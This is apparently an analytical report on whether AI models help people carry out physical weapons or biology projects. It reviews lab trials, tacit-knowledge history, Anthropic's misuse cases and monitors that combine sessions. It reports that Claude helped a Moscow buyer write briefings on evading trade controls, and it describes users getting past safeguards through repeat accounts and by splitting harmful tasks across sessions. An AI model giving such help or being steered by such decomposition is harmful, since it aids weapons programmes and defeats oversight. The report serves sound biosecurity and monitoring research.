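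People with some relevant training, such as a science graduate or a specialist in a neighbouring field, fall between the two groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such specialists may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They would know how to work carefully and keep records, and would be more likely to notice a wrong answer. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but its participants had so little experience that the comparison provides almost no evidence about professionals.

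Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds concern people with basic training, and trials like Active Site's are directly relevant to them. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns expert-backed teams working on something new, and no published laboratory trial comes close to testing that. Experts did better with AI in some of the written planning trials, but there is no comparable evidence from laboratory work.

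Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices, who are fairly similar in ability. The gap between a scientist three years past a PhD and a professor with twenty years of experience may be larger than any improvement AI could give either of them. One solution is for each expert to do one task with AI and a similar one without it, much as some novices did in the computer-based trial, with half of the experts starting with AI. But it is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult yet different enough that doing the first isn't practice for the second. Recruiting enough experts for random assignment to even out the differences would also work, but it would cost much more.

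Researchers have also done relatively little to study novices who plan an experiment with AI and have trained staff or automated equipment carry it out, as *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out. This arrangement would largely remove the obstacles that stopped most of Active Site's participants, and the much larger gains from computer-based trials would become more relevant. Trained staff could also notice that something was wrong, so a realistic trial would have to measure how often they do.

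### A trial that dates while it runs

By the time a careful study of this kind is published, most people have stopped using the models it tested. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, six weeks into the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. When the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. The reanalysis, which changed the interpretation of the results, came nine months after that.

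A researcher who worked on the trial drew lessons from this for METR. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a long trial. The researcher proposes running large trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check whether the quicker tests measure the right things. Each new model would still go through the quick tests. A trial that covers several models at once would be more efficient than one for each release.

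The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the expense is fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use costs little. Skilled staff were harder to find than money. A team of four spent more than a year on the work, which included designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting 153 people.

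If trials ran twice a year, a model would be on sale for months before anyone knew how much it helped people with lab work. METR's researcher considers that tolerable only where the developer can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. A developer can't do that with a model that people have already downloaded. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show a large effect before starting on them wouldn't have them ready in time.

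## How much does hands-on know-how limit what advice can do?

Some of Active Site's novices had the right materials and method but still failed in the lab. The usual explanation for such failures is a lack of tacit knowledge, and researchers disagree about how much the need for it protects against misuse. Scholars who study weapons programmes have repeatedly found that written instructions were of little use without people who had done the work before. Some biosecurity scientists respond that students learn the basic skills within weeks.

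### From Polanyi to Collins

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and wrote about scientific practice in the mid-20th century. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that the idea had a political purpose. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of research, as he believed Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done. If the knowledge that made science work was personal, no state could possess it, and only scientists were fit to manage science. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) also traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they often can't put into words.

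Polanyi's argument is strongest if tacit knowledge can never be put into words. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's complaint that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is". Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, like the rules of a language.

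Some of this knowledge stops being tacit over time. Collins (2001) describes habits that one scientist picks up from another during a laboratory visit without either noticing. As a field matures, its scientists recognise and explain many of these habits, though not necessarily all. Once someone has explained a habit in writing, a language model can learn it.

### What a model could pass on

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) use a similar division for biosecurity in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio article from October. They divide tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds.

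Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down but that often stays unwritten or hard to find. In the greenhouse example, an experienced hobbyist might know not to buy a moisture sensor with exposed metal. The shop doesn't mention the problem, but anyone who has lost seedlings to it could explain it in a sentence. A model can convey this knowledge in text if someone has written it down or if the model can infer it from how metal behaves in wet soil. GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test suggests that models can already supply a good deal of this knowledge, though a beginner still has to ask for it.

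Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. Soldering a wire is a simple example. A model can describe how molten solder should flow, and it can recognise from a photograph that a dull, lumpy joint is probably bad. With live video, it might detect that a beginner is taking the iron away too soon. She still has to practise, but she learns more from each failed joint if she gets feedback on what went wrong. That feedback is limited to what the camera can capture, which doesn't include how hard she is pressing. Live guidance can also be plainly wrong, as with the imaginary red button in the Los Alamos pilot.

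Communal tacit knowledge is know-how that a group holds through working together. Cooks who have shared a kitchen for years know who will take over the sauce when orders back up, but none of them could write out the whole system, and much of it would be lost if half of them left. A model can keep a team's records and write its handover notes, but it can't give strangers the habits of people who have worked together. It might make a smaller team possible, though. The greenhouse beginner got plumbing, electronics and programming advice from one source and had nobody to coordinate with. A model can replace specialists who mainly gave advice, but it does little to replace those who did the physical work.

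### Nuclear weapons and lost skills

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work. Drawing on the historical record and designers' recollections, it argues that much of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons exists in people and not in "words, equations, or diagrams". If design work stopped and the designers had nobody to train, it argues, nuclear weapons would in an important sense become uninvented. A later generation could build them again, but the work would partly resemble inventing them anew.

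Nobody has tested this on a whole weapon, but smaller losses of know-how have occurred. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons, mention an American example from the early 2000s. Specialists had retired after the Cold War, and the government struggled to reproduce a material for its Trident missile warheads as costs rose.

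Dennis adds evidence that such knowledge spreads slowly. American weapons laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, and had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. The second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952, failed in its first two tests even though its staff could read everything the first had written down. The Soviet Union had documents from a spy inside the American project and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had.

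These cases don't isolate the effect of know-how. The second laboratory's designers deliberately tried new materials and techniques, which would have made failure more likely for anyone. The Soviet Union spent its four years building an entire nuclear industry, which it would have had to do however skilled its people were. Both cases do show that a country can have the documents and still be far from finished.

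Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment from the 1960s in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists to produce a credible nuclear weapon design from unclassified sources. They had doctorates in physics but no special knowledge of nuclear weapons. Their success seems to suggest that hands-on know-how matters less, but they only had to produce the design on paper. In written planning trials of AI models, people also did much better than anyone has yet done in a laboratory.

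Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme, but is likely to make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This middle position fits the evidence well.

### Barriers to biological weapons

Two scholars applied these ideas to biology. Kathleen Vogel's 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* criticised threat assessments for concentrating on technology and neglecting the people and institutions that make it work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the subject of the 2016 roundtable, compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum Shinrikyo programmes. She interviewed former participants in the American and Soviet programmes. She explains how the programmes fared by conditions inside them, such as management and division of work, and by outside conditions such as foreign help, money and political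 support.

The clearest evidence about know-how in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* comes from transfers between Soviet sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts that one institute sent detailed written procedures and samples to a production site in Kazakhstan. The staff there were professionals with state support, but they could not reproduce the work until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting it to local conditions then took another three years, and the whole effort took five.

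Mismanagement wasted much of the Soviet programme's knowledge. The security service, the Communist Party and the trade unions all had representatives inside the facilities. Secrecy kept teams apart, so advances at one site often failed to reach the others, and some staff falsified results. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply in the roundtable, the Soviet programme started 20 years before the American one, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same amount. The American programme had problems too, including repeated reorganisations and nobody to defend it to political leaders.

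Aum Shinrikyo had money and years of relatively little interference, but it ran its programme much like the Soviet Union's and lacked the Soviet scientific base. It also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention. The smaller covert programmes, including Aum's, chose people for loyalty over skill and made decisions in an atmosphere of fear. The Iraqi government likewise replaced experienced scientists with party loyalists. Freedom from interference wasn't enough in South Africa either, where the programme's director used his independence to enrich himself.

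Each case had so many causes of failure that it is hard to say how much tacit knowledge contributed. In the roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans also objected that the book never makes clear what counts as success. He pointed out that a Soviet accident in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, even though the programme was still years away from the weapon it wanted. He also disputed that the South African programme had failed, because its main task was to provide means of assassination and it did so.

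Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she meant a working weapon able to cause mass casualties, and that an agent by itself is not a weapon. Her definition is reasonable for comparing states but less suitable for judging what an individual could do, because someone with much smaller aims than an army faces fewer of the barriers she describes. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wondered how the Soviet programme, with its long list of problems, had "ever produced anything useful at all". Evidently a badly run programme with large gaps in its know-how can still do dangerous work if it has enough money and time.

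### Skills that take weeks and skills that take years

In its article, SecureBio accepts that tacit knowledge exists but objects to treating it as a single barrier. Jia and colleagues, who say their team has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, arrange skills by how long they take to learn. The greenhouse equivalents in the table are rough.

| Skill | Greenhouse equivalent | Time to learn, according to SecureBio |
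|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Soldering a wire | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Following the wiring plan | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting a blown fuse | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Redesigning the watering for a different pump | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Explaining a flood that no forum has discussed | Years |

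They regard expert judgment as a real obstacle for novices, but they claim that basic laboratory skill is not an obstacle and that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skill. As evidence that such skill is common, they cite an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year, and amateurs who work in community laboratories or at home. They add that training material is widely available and that many procedures tolerate mistakes.

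The numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills. They are much weaker evidence of how often an isolated person succeeds, because degree students have teachers, working equipment and technicians nearby, and counts of graduates leave out those who dropped out. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, which a supervised course provides and a solitary novice lacks. The amateurs are a closer comparison, but estimating their success rate requires counting abandoned projects as well as successful ones, and nobody seems to have counted the abandoned ones.

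Active Site's internet-only group is a better test because its members had no teacher. Most of them passed the liquid-handling warm-up within the eight weeks, but fewer than one in five completed the DNA assembly task. This supports SecureBio's ordering and roughly supports its estimate that manual techniques take weeks to learn without supervision. It also shows that few people progress from separate techniques to a finished procedure in that time, even in a laboratory someone else has equipped.

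Student teams and amateurs have also served as evidence for the opposite view. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos recall their earlier finding that the everyday experience of competition teams and do-it-yourself biologists contradicts, or at least complicates, the belief that biology has become easy to engineer. Both readings can be right, because many students learn to do something in a laboratory but also find that much of what they attempt doesn't work.

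SecureBio's ordering suggests that an AI adviser and a patient beginner could make up for each other's weaknesses. The skills that take people years to learn, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, consist largely of judgment that an expert can put into words, and models now outscore specialists on some written troubleshooting tests. The skills a model can't perform for anyone are mostly ones people learn in weeks. How well the pairing would work depends on whether the beginner notices and reports the right details.

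Equipment can also reduce the skill people need. Dennis writes that a standard method for copying DNA once worked only for one gifted technician per laboratory, and that laboratories now run it on a purchased machine. Marris and colleagues quote an article that calls the wider engineering effort in biology a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a recent example from Shanghai, where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. The person making the request needs less know-how than before, but that know-how had moved to the staff, because people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with several equipment failures.

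### RAND's argument and its critics

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND perspective, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio. They want safety assessors to stop assuming that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. In their view, what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities, and a model can give guidance on each in words.

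Brent and McKelvey cite as evidence a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no scientific training and built a bomb using information from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes show that he did more than follow instructions, because he chose between options and repeatedly worked through unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques that concern them.

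The case proves that one determined amateur could teach himself difficult practical work, but not how often that happens, because people who try and give up are rarely studied. He also worked with chemicals, while much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about the unpredictability of living organisms. And he had no AI model. If the internet alone was enough for him, his success is evidence that the barrier was already low, which leaves less for AI to add in a case like his.

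Brent and McKelvey's other evidence came from conversations with three 2024 models about a virology test case. They judged the guidance accurate, but nobody carried out the work, and they chose the questions and assessed the answers themselves. Active Site's novices had newer models, yet Rodriguez and colleagues found that they still ended up with wrong materials or methods in many cases. A model can evidently give good answers to a well-informed questioner and poor ones to a beginner. RAND's argument looks stronger for 2026 models, which cope better with badly written questions, than for the models it was based on.

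Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects defining tacit knowledge as a set of tips that people can put into words. She argues that this definition leaves out the difficult part, which includes an individual's unconscious habits, a team's shared practices and an organisation's culture. She also argues that novices can't tell good AI advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't give someone skill.

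Her point about judging advice was well supported in 2025, but it matters less as models improve, because someone who nearly always receives correct advice rarely needs to judge it. The point about perfect instructions should hold for longer. It is consistent with Active Site's trial, in which some people chose correctly and still failed, though better feedback during the work might have helped some of them succeed.

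Vogel is also sceptical about the near term. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she accepts that AI could become a concern for biological weapons but says the possibility "remains distant". Revill and Jefferson took a position between the camps as early as 2014. They found that information technology had partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge, and warned that ignoring the rest distorts judgements of the threat.

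### Documents, visitors and conversation

In the historical cases, passing on knowledge through documents mostly failed, while visits by experienced people mostly worked, though slowly. An AI adviser is somewhere between the two. It can answer questions and change its advice when something goes wrong, but it can't handle the equipment or notice a bad habit that nobody has shown it. No historical programme had anything like this, so these cases can't show how much conversation alone achieves.

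The record suggests a limit. At the site in Kazakhstan, adaptation took three years even though experts were there from the start. If people who knew the work well and were on site needed that long, better answers to questions would not have cut the time to weeks. Much of the delay came from running experiments and waiting for results. However, a smaller project would have less to adapt, and the Soviet programme was not especially efficient.

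Researchers could measure the difference with a harmless experiment in which beginners build the same electronic device from a kit with a few faults. One group would get written instructions, another a text-only model, a third a model watching by live video, and a fourth an experienced person at the bench. If the video group did nearly as well as the group with a person, that would mean a model can pass on most of the useful know-how. A large gap would support the historians. The researchers would need to give each group separate scores for choosing what to do and for doing it, because Active Site's original results did not clearly separate the two.

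### Money, time, secrecy and teamwork

Many of the barriers in the historical studies had little to do with know-how. Much of the damage came from fear, political interference and corruption, which are organisational problems. A person working alone has no rival departments or party officials, so those failures are poor evidence that the person would fail. But that person also has only their own labour and income to draw on, and has to finish each stage before starting the next.

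Know-how affects how much time and money a project needs, which is why Dennis's middle position has larger consequences than it first appears to. Suppose a hobbyist is stuck on a difficult fault. Each month there is a chance d that she gives up or runs out of money. If she keeps going, there is a chance p that she solves it that month. Her chance of ever solving it is

p(1 − d) ÷ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)].

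| Monthly chance of having to stop | Solves it 10% of the time each month | Solves it 20% of the time each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 66% | 79% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% |

If someone has unlimited time, a lack of know-how only delays them. If they have a 20% chance of stopping each month, doubling their monthly chance of finding a solution raises their overall chance from 29% to 44%. A state programme with secure funding is closer to the first case. A terrorist group on the run, or an individual who has to hide the work, is more likely to have to stop, so delays often keep them from finishing.

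Secrecy raises d, because a secret project risks discovery every month, and lowers p, because the person running it can't ask colleagues for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats secrecy as one of the main reasons covert programmes do bad science. AI may make the most difference here compared with the past, because a secretive person can ask a model questions that would alarm a colleague, although the model's provider may still see them.

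Her policy proposals aim to raise the risk that a covert programme has to stop. She recommends export controls and inspections partly because interruptions set a programme back even when nobody is caught. Controls force it to combine supplies from different sources. These may not be compatible, and using them takes more experiments and more skill. In the table, better advice alone raises the chance of success from 66% to 79%. If the monthly risk of having to stop also rises from 5% to 20%, the chance of success falls to 44%, below the original 66%.

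## Has anyone used AI this way?

People have used AI for weeks at a time on physical projects connected with weapons or dangerous viruses, but most of the documented users were professionals. The most detailed public evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons and five concern biology. None of these eleven cases involved a chatbot guiding a beginner through a whole project.

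The cases most relevant to sustained guidance involve a weapons group in Yemen, a buyer in Moscow and a scientist studying bird flu.

### A failed rocket test

The weapons group worked in northern Yemen on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and a family of other missiles. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software and test it in simulation. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic gives no dates, but it calls the effort sustained and says that no single session revealed the group's full intent.

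The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was back on Claude trying to work out why. This is the closest documented parallel to the greenhouse beginner's flood, because people took a problem from a physical test back to the model that had helped with the design. Anthropic's account doesn't say whether Claude answered or whether its explanation was right, so the episode is good evidence that weapons builders want help with troubleshooting, but it doesn't show how well that help works.

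Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The company banned the accounts and shared information with public and private partners. It has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. However, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so the bans don't prevent the group from using it.

How much the help added depends on what the group could already do, but Anthropic doesn't name the group. Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. McPhillips writes slightly more cautiously in the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that it "appears to" point to them.

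If they are right, the group was part of a large weapons programme that had engineers and workshops long before the group used Claude. XCEPT, which researches cross-border conflict, reports that the Houthis make many of their own weapons and have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites a United Nations panel's count of 101 ballistic missiles fired between September 2024 and July 2025.

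It also had the means to keep trying, so faster troubleshooting would mostly have saved it time. We can't infer from this case how often the same help would keep an isolated person's project from failing.

### A buyer with ordinary questions

In the second case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find and buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The orders ranged from measuring instruments to oxygen equipment for aircrew.

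Claude helped with almost every part of a single stage. It looked for suppliers, wrote requests for quotes in three languages, drafted tender documents and handled letters about deliveries. With browser automation software, it collected prices for about 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets. Anthropic says this automated work that would have taken a procurement clerk a lot of manual effort.

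That saved labour but probably didn't add a new ability, since a procurement manager presumably already knew how to make purchases. Saving labour can still matter to a long project, because a month spent comparing quotes delays building by a month.

Anthropic says procurement is particularly hard to catch because each request seems mundane. One of this manager's five lines of work, for example, was building a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. But elsewhere in the account, Claude helped write briefings for the manager's director that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls.

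Anthropic doesn't say how long the work went on or mention any blocked requests. It banned the account and added monitoring to detect attempts to open new ones. It could not confirm the final customer for some orders. The manager said at least one order had already shipped, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of the goods ended up in a weapon.

### Thousands of messages about bird flu

The scientist in the third case worked outside the United States, in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. Claude helped to plan studies, analyse data, interpret results, decide which experiments to run first and edit the write-up. Claude helped with more stages of a scientific project in this case than in any other in the report.

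The research was dual-use. It could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain, and it also carried a risk of laboratory accidents. All the evidence suggested that the plan was in its very early phases, although labels in the data were consistent with the research group having virus samples.

Anthropic's safeguards block high-risk biology on its stronger models, and all of these exchanges used its weakest class of models. The company judged the help mainly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. It discovered the work in May 2026 and banned the user.

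Anthropic's description of the help as "clerical" may be accurate, though it is a modest word for help with planning studies and setting priorities. A model can take part in every stage of a project and add little to any of them. Even the strongest agents tested on LabBench rarely chose the right next experiment, and the models in this case were much weaker. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody outside the company can check its judgment without the messages.

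The number of messages isn't conclusive either. Two thousand messages over six weeks would be about 24 prompts a day if half were replies, which is close to the average for Active Site's novices.

### The other eight cases

Anthropic's remaining cases range from an hour's work to what may have been months. It withheld the countries in the biology cases.

| Project | Sign of how long it lasted | What the model did |
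|---|---|---|
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Many drafts of a proposal of more than 200 pages | Wrote and criticised drafts, built some software |
| Drone swarm, Russia | Began in mid-May 2026 | Wrote and tested software |
| Software for suppressing air defences, China | 12 versions | Designed and wrote software |
| Intelligence on directed-energy weapons, China | Dozens of sessions | Gathered public information, drafted briefings |
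| Research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Continued after bans in May 2026 | Edited research documents, after safeguards blocked the first requests |
| Research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | About an hour | Drafted a whole grant application |
| Atlas of animal venoms | Not stated | Helped to build the atlas and design related molecules |
| Redesign of toxins | Quarterly progress reports | Helped with computer-based design and reports |

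The drone project is the only weapons case with a start date. Since the report covers activity up to August, the work lasted less than four months. The team loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards, so the project had gone beyond writing code and running simulations. Anthropic believes the team was a small group of freelancers, and Anthropic could not verify the team's claims of state funding.

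In the toxin case, the quarterly reports suggest that the researcher returned to Claude over months. Anthropic's biological safeguards allowed most of this work and the venom work. The company says this was intentional, because the safeguards are meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, and these researchers were studying new molecules with largely medical purposes.

The chikungunya case shows that banning an account doesn't necessarily end a project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the first requests for help with a grant application, and the company then banned the accounts behind the service that had sent them. The operator regained access within days, and the research continued, with Claude helping to edit documents about it.

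### Skilled users first

Anthropic says the people in the four weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. The biology cases involved working scientists, several of them with state support. These users were much better placed than the person of average ability whom Amodei worries about.

This gives some support to the critics of novice trials, who expect trained people to benefit first. But professionals may also be easier to find, because a drone team that works every day for months produces far more suspicious material than a beginner who gives up after two weeks. The beginner would also be an unlikely choice for a report on the most notable cases. The absence of novices could therefore mean that few have tried, that those who tried made no progress, or that Anthropic did not notice them.

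The cases also involve models that are no longer the strongest available. None of the weapons or biology users had Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. In tests published the same day as the report, Anthropic found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts. In a repeat of the bird flu case, a current model without safeguards might give much more than clerical help.

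### Did the scientists mean harm?

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant to be weaponised, but considers such work at a military institution concerning. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its technology for nefarious purposes.

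Two people who read the report before its release were more certain. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said it gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

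Other experts doubted that the evidence supported this. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The diseases studied are current public health threats, so research on them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding, their institutions' affiliations and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme before judging whether research was part of one.

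The researchers' secrecy is the most suspicious fact in several of the cases. Koblentz said it could be a sign of weapons work, or of scientists trying to get the best tools to help their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same help their colleagues in the United States and Europe get.

Secrecy is weak evidence here because anyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has a reason to hide that. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 of these research projects belongs to a weapons programme, and that 95% of the weapons projects and 90% of the innocent ones conceal their location. Among the projects that conceal it, the share belonging to a weapons programme is

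(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0105,

or barely more than the original 1%. The toxin researcher's request that Claude keep the substances vague in progress reports is harder to explain by location. Even so, scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to be guarded about unpublished work.

On this evidence, Koblentz's caution is more reasonable than Weber's certainty. Anthropic may still have been right to act, because a company can reasonably ban a user on a suspicion far too weak to show that a state has a weapons programme. Wrongly taking a tool away from a scientist does much less harm than missing a weapons project that could kill many people.

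Some accounts also made Anthropic's findings sound more alarming. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips describes all 35 as having "potentially concerning activity". Gounder writes that the bird flu scientist spent weeks trying to make a strain better suited to spreading between people, while Anthropic describes an early plan for experiments in animals.

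### Other companies, police and courts

Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes OpenAI's February report on misuse, which covers romance scams, people posing as lawyers and US officials, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a network that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and automate its accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) discusses hackers who use AI to exploit software flaws. These cases show people building AI into continuing operations, but the work is digital and doesn't involve making a physical device function.

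Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The shortage of comparable cases may therefore reflect what companies choose to disclose as much as what their users do.

Police and court records have linked chatbots to individual attacks. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the soldier responsible for a truck explosion outside a hotel had used ChatGPT to look up information for the attack. He belonged to the US Army's Special Forces, so he was not a novice. According to a US federal complaint made public that June, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Both accounts describe people looking up information rather than getting sustained guidance across a project.

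### What a company can and cannot see

A provider sees only what people type and what the model writes, not the workshop, the laboratory or the conversations between colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the Yemen group's overall programme. It learned of the rocket test because the group came back with questions, and the group might have had no reason to mention the test if it had succeeded.

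People can also spread their work over several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that people may use different models at different points. The developer of the air-defence software in Anthropic's report ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic could see what Claude contributed, but the other model might have done more or less of the work than Claude did.

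Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, rather than typical examples, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common such projects are or whether skilled users outnumber beginners. Anthropic also published the cases voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for catching and publishing them. He added that no US government policy requires developers to assess their models for national security-level biological risks.

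Anthropic also had an interest in how the report came across. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, an Associated Press story, notes that the report appeared while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A report of this kind advertises both how powerful the models are and how watchful the company is. It also supports a policy Anthropic favours, reserving the strongest biology abilities for vetted users. But the company also admits that some of the Yemen group's requests got through and that the chikungunya operator was back within days, facts that a report written purely as advertising would probably have left out.

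*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes how independent researchers doubted an earlier Anthropic report on cyberattacks, arguing that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. That objection looks weak now, which is a reason not to dismiss a provider's account just because it is surprising, but the new cases are no easier to check.

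The weapons cases may be easier to check than the biology ones. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered this kind of work from recovered hardware and public sources. Software recovered from the wreckage of a failed rocket might show whether the code resembled what Claude had written. It would be much harder to confirm what a model contributed to a virus study that had barely moved beyond planning.

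## Can monitors detect a harmful project spread over many sessions?

A monitor is a separate system that reads a model's interactions and flags suspected misuse. Many monitors judge one message or one session at a time, so they can miss a group like the one in Yemen. According to Anthropic, no single session revealed that group's full intent. In published tests, monitors that combine a user's sessions catch many more of these spread-out projects but still miss about a quarter. The tests use short, mostly digital tasks, and none covers a physical project that lasts months.

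Researchers usually report a monitor's recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If a monitor reads 100 harmful accounts and 100 harmless ones, and flags 75 of the harmful accounts and 5 of the harmless ones, its recall is 75%, its precision is 94% and its false positive rate is 5%.

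### Why one session is not enough

Sometimes every session in a harmful project is slightly suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that what a monitor sees in each session is 1.3 times as likely to come from a harmful project as from a harmless one. One session then says almost nothing. Ten sessions multiply the odds that the project is harmful by

1.3^10 ≈ 14,

and forty sessions multiply them by about 36,000. A monitor that starts afresh each time never combines this evidence. The real gain would be much smaller, because sessions from the same project are not independent. Someone who asks about one pump will probably ask about another, whatever the pumps are for.

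In other projects, no single session is suspicious, and only the combination is informative. The greenhouse pump's purpose, for example, was clear only from the account as a whole. Adding up suspicion scores doesn't help here, because each score is close to zero. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that a monitor therefore has to record what each session supplied, since it can't predict which parts will matter.

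A model's own refusals have the same weakness. Isak and Dressman gave nine models the same harmful tasks in different forms, over 1,080 runs. The tasks succeeded 18.7% of the time as a single request and 37.4% of the time when split across separate sessions. For two of the models, the form made little difference.

### From one conversation to a whole account

The first monitors for decomposition read a conversation as it grew. Chen and colleagues published one of these, a sequential monitor, in 2025, along with a collection of harmful and harmless tasks divided into steps. At each new request, the monitor reads the request together with the earlier ones and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. Chen and colleagues reported that even cheap models did this well.

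Later work also suggests that conversation history helps monitors detect misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) adapted the same collection and tested a monitor that judges an AI agent's latest action. The monitor caught 78% of harmful transcripts when given only the latest message and 94% when also given the conversation so far, with a false positive rate of at most 10% in both cases.

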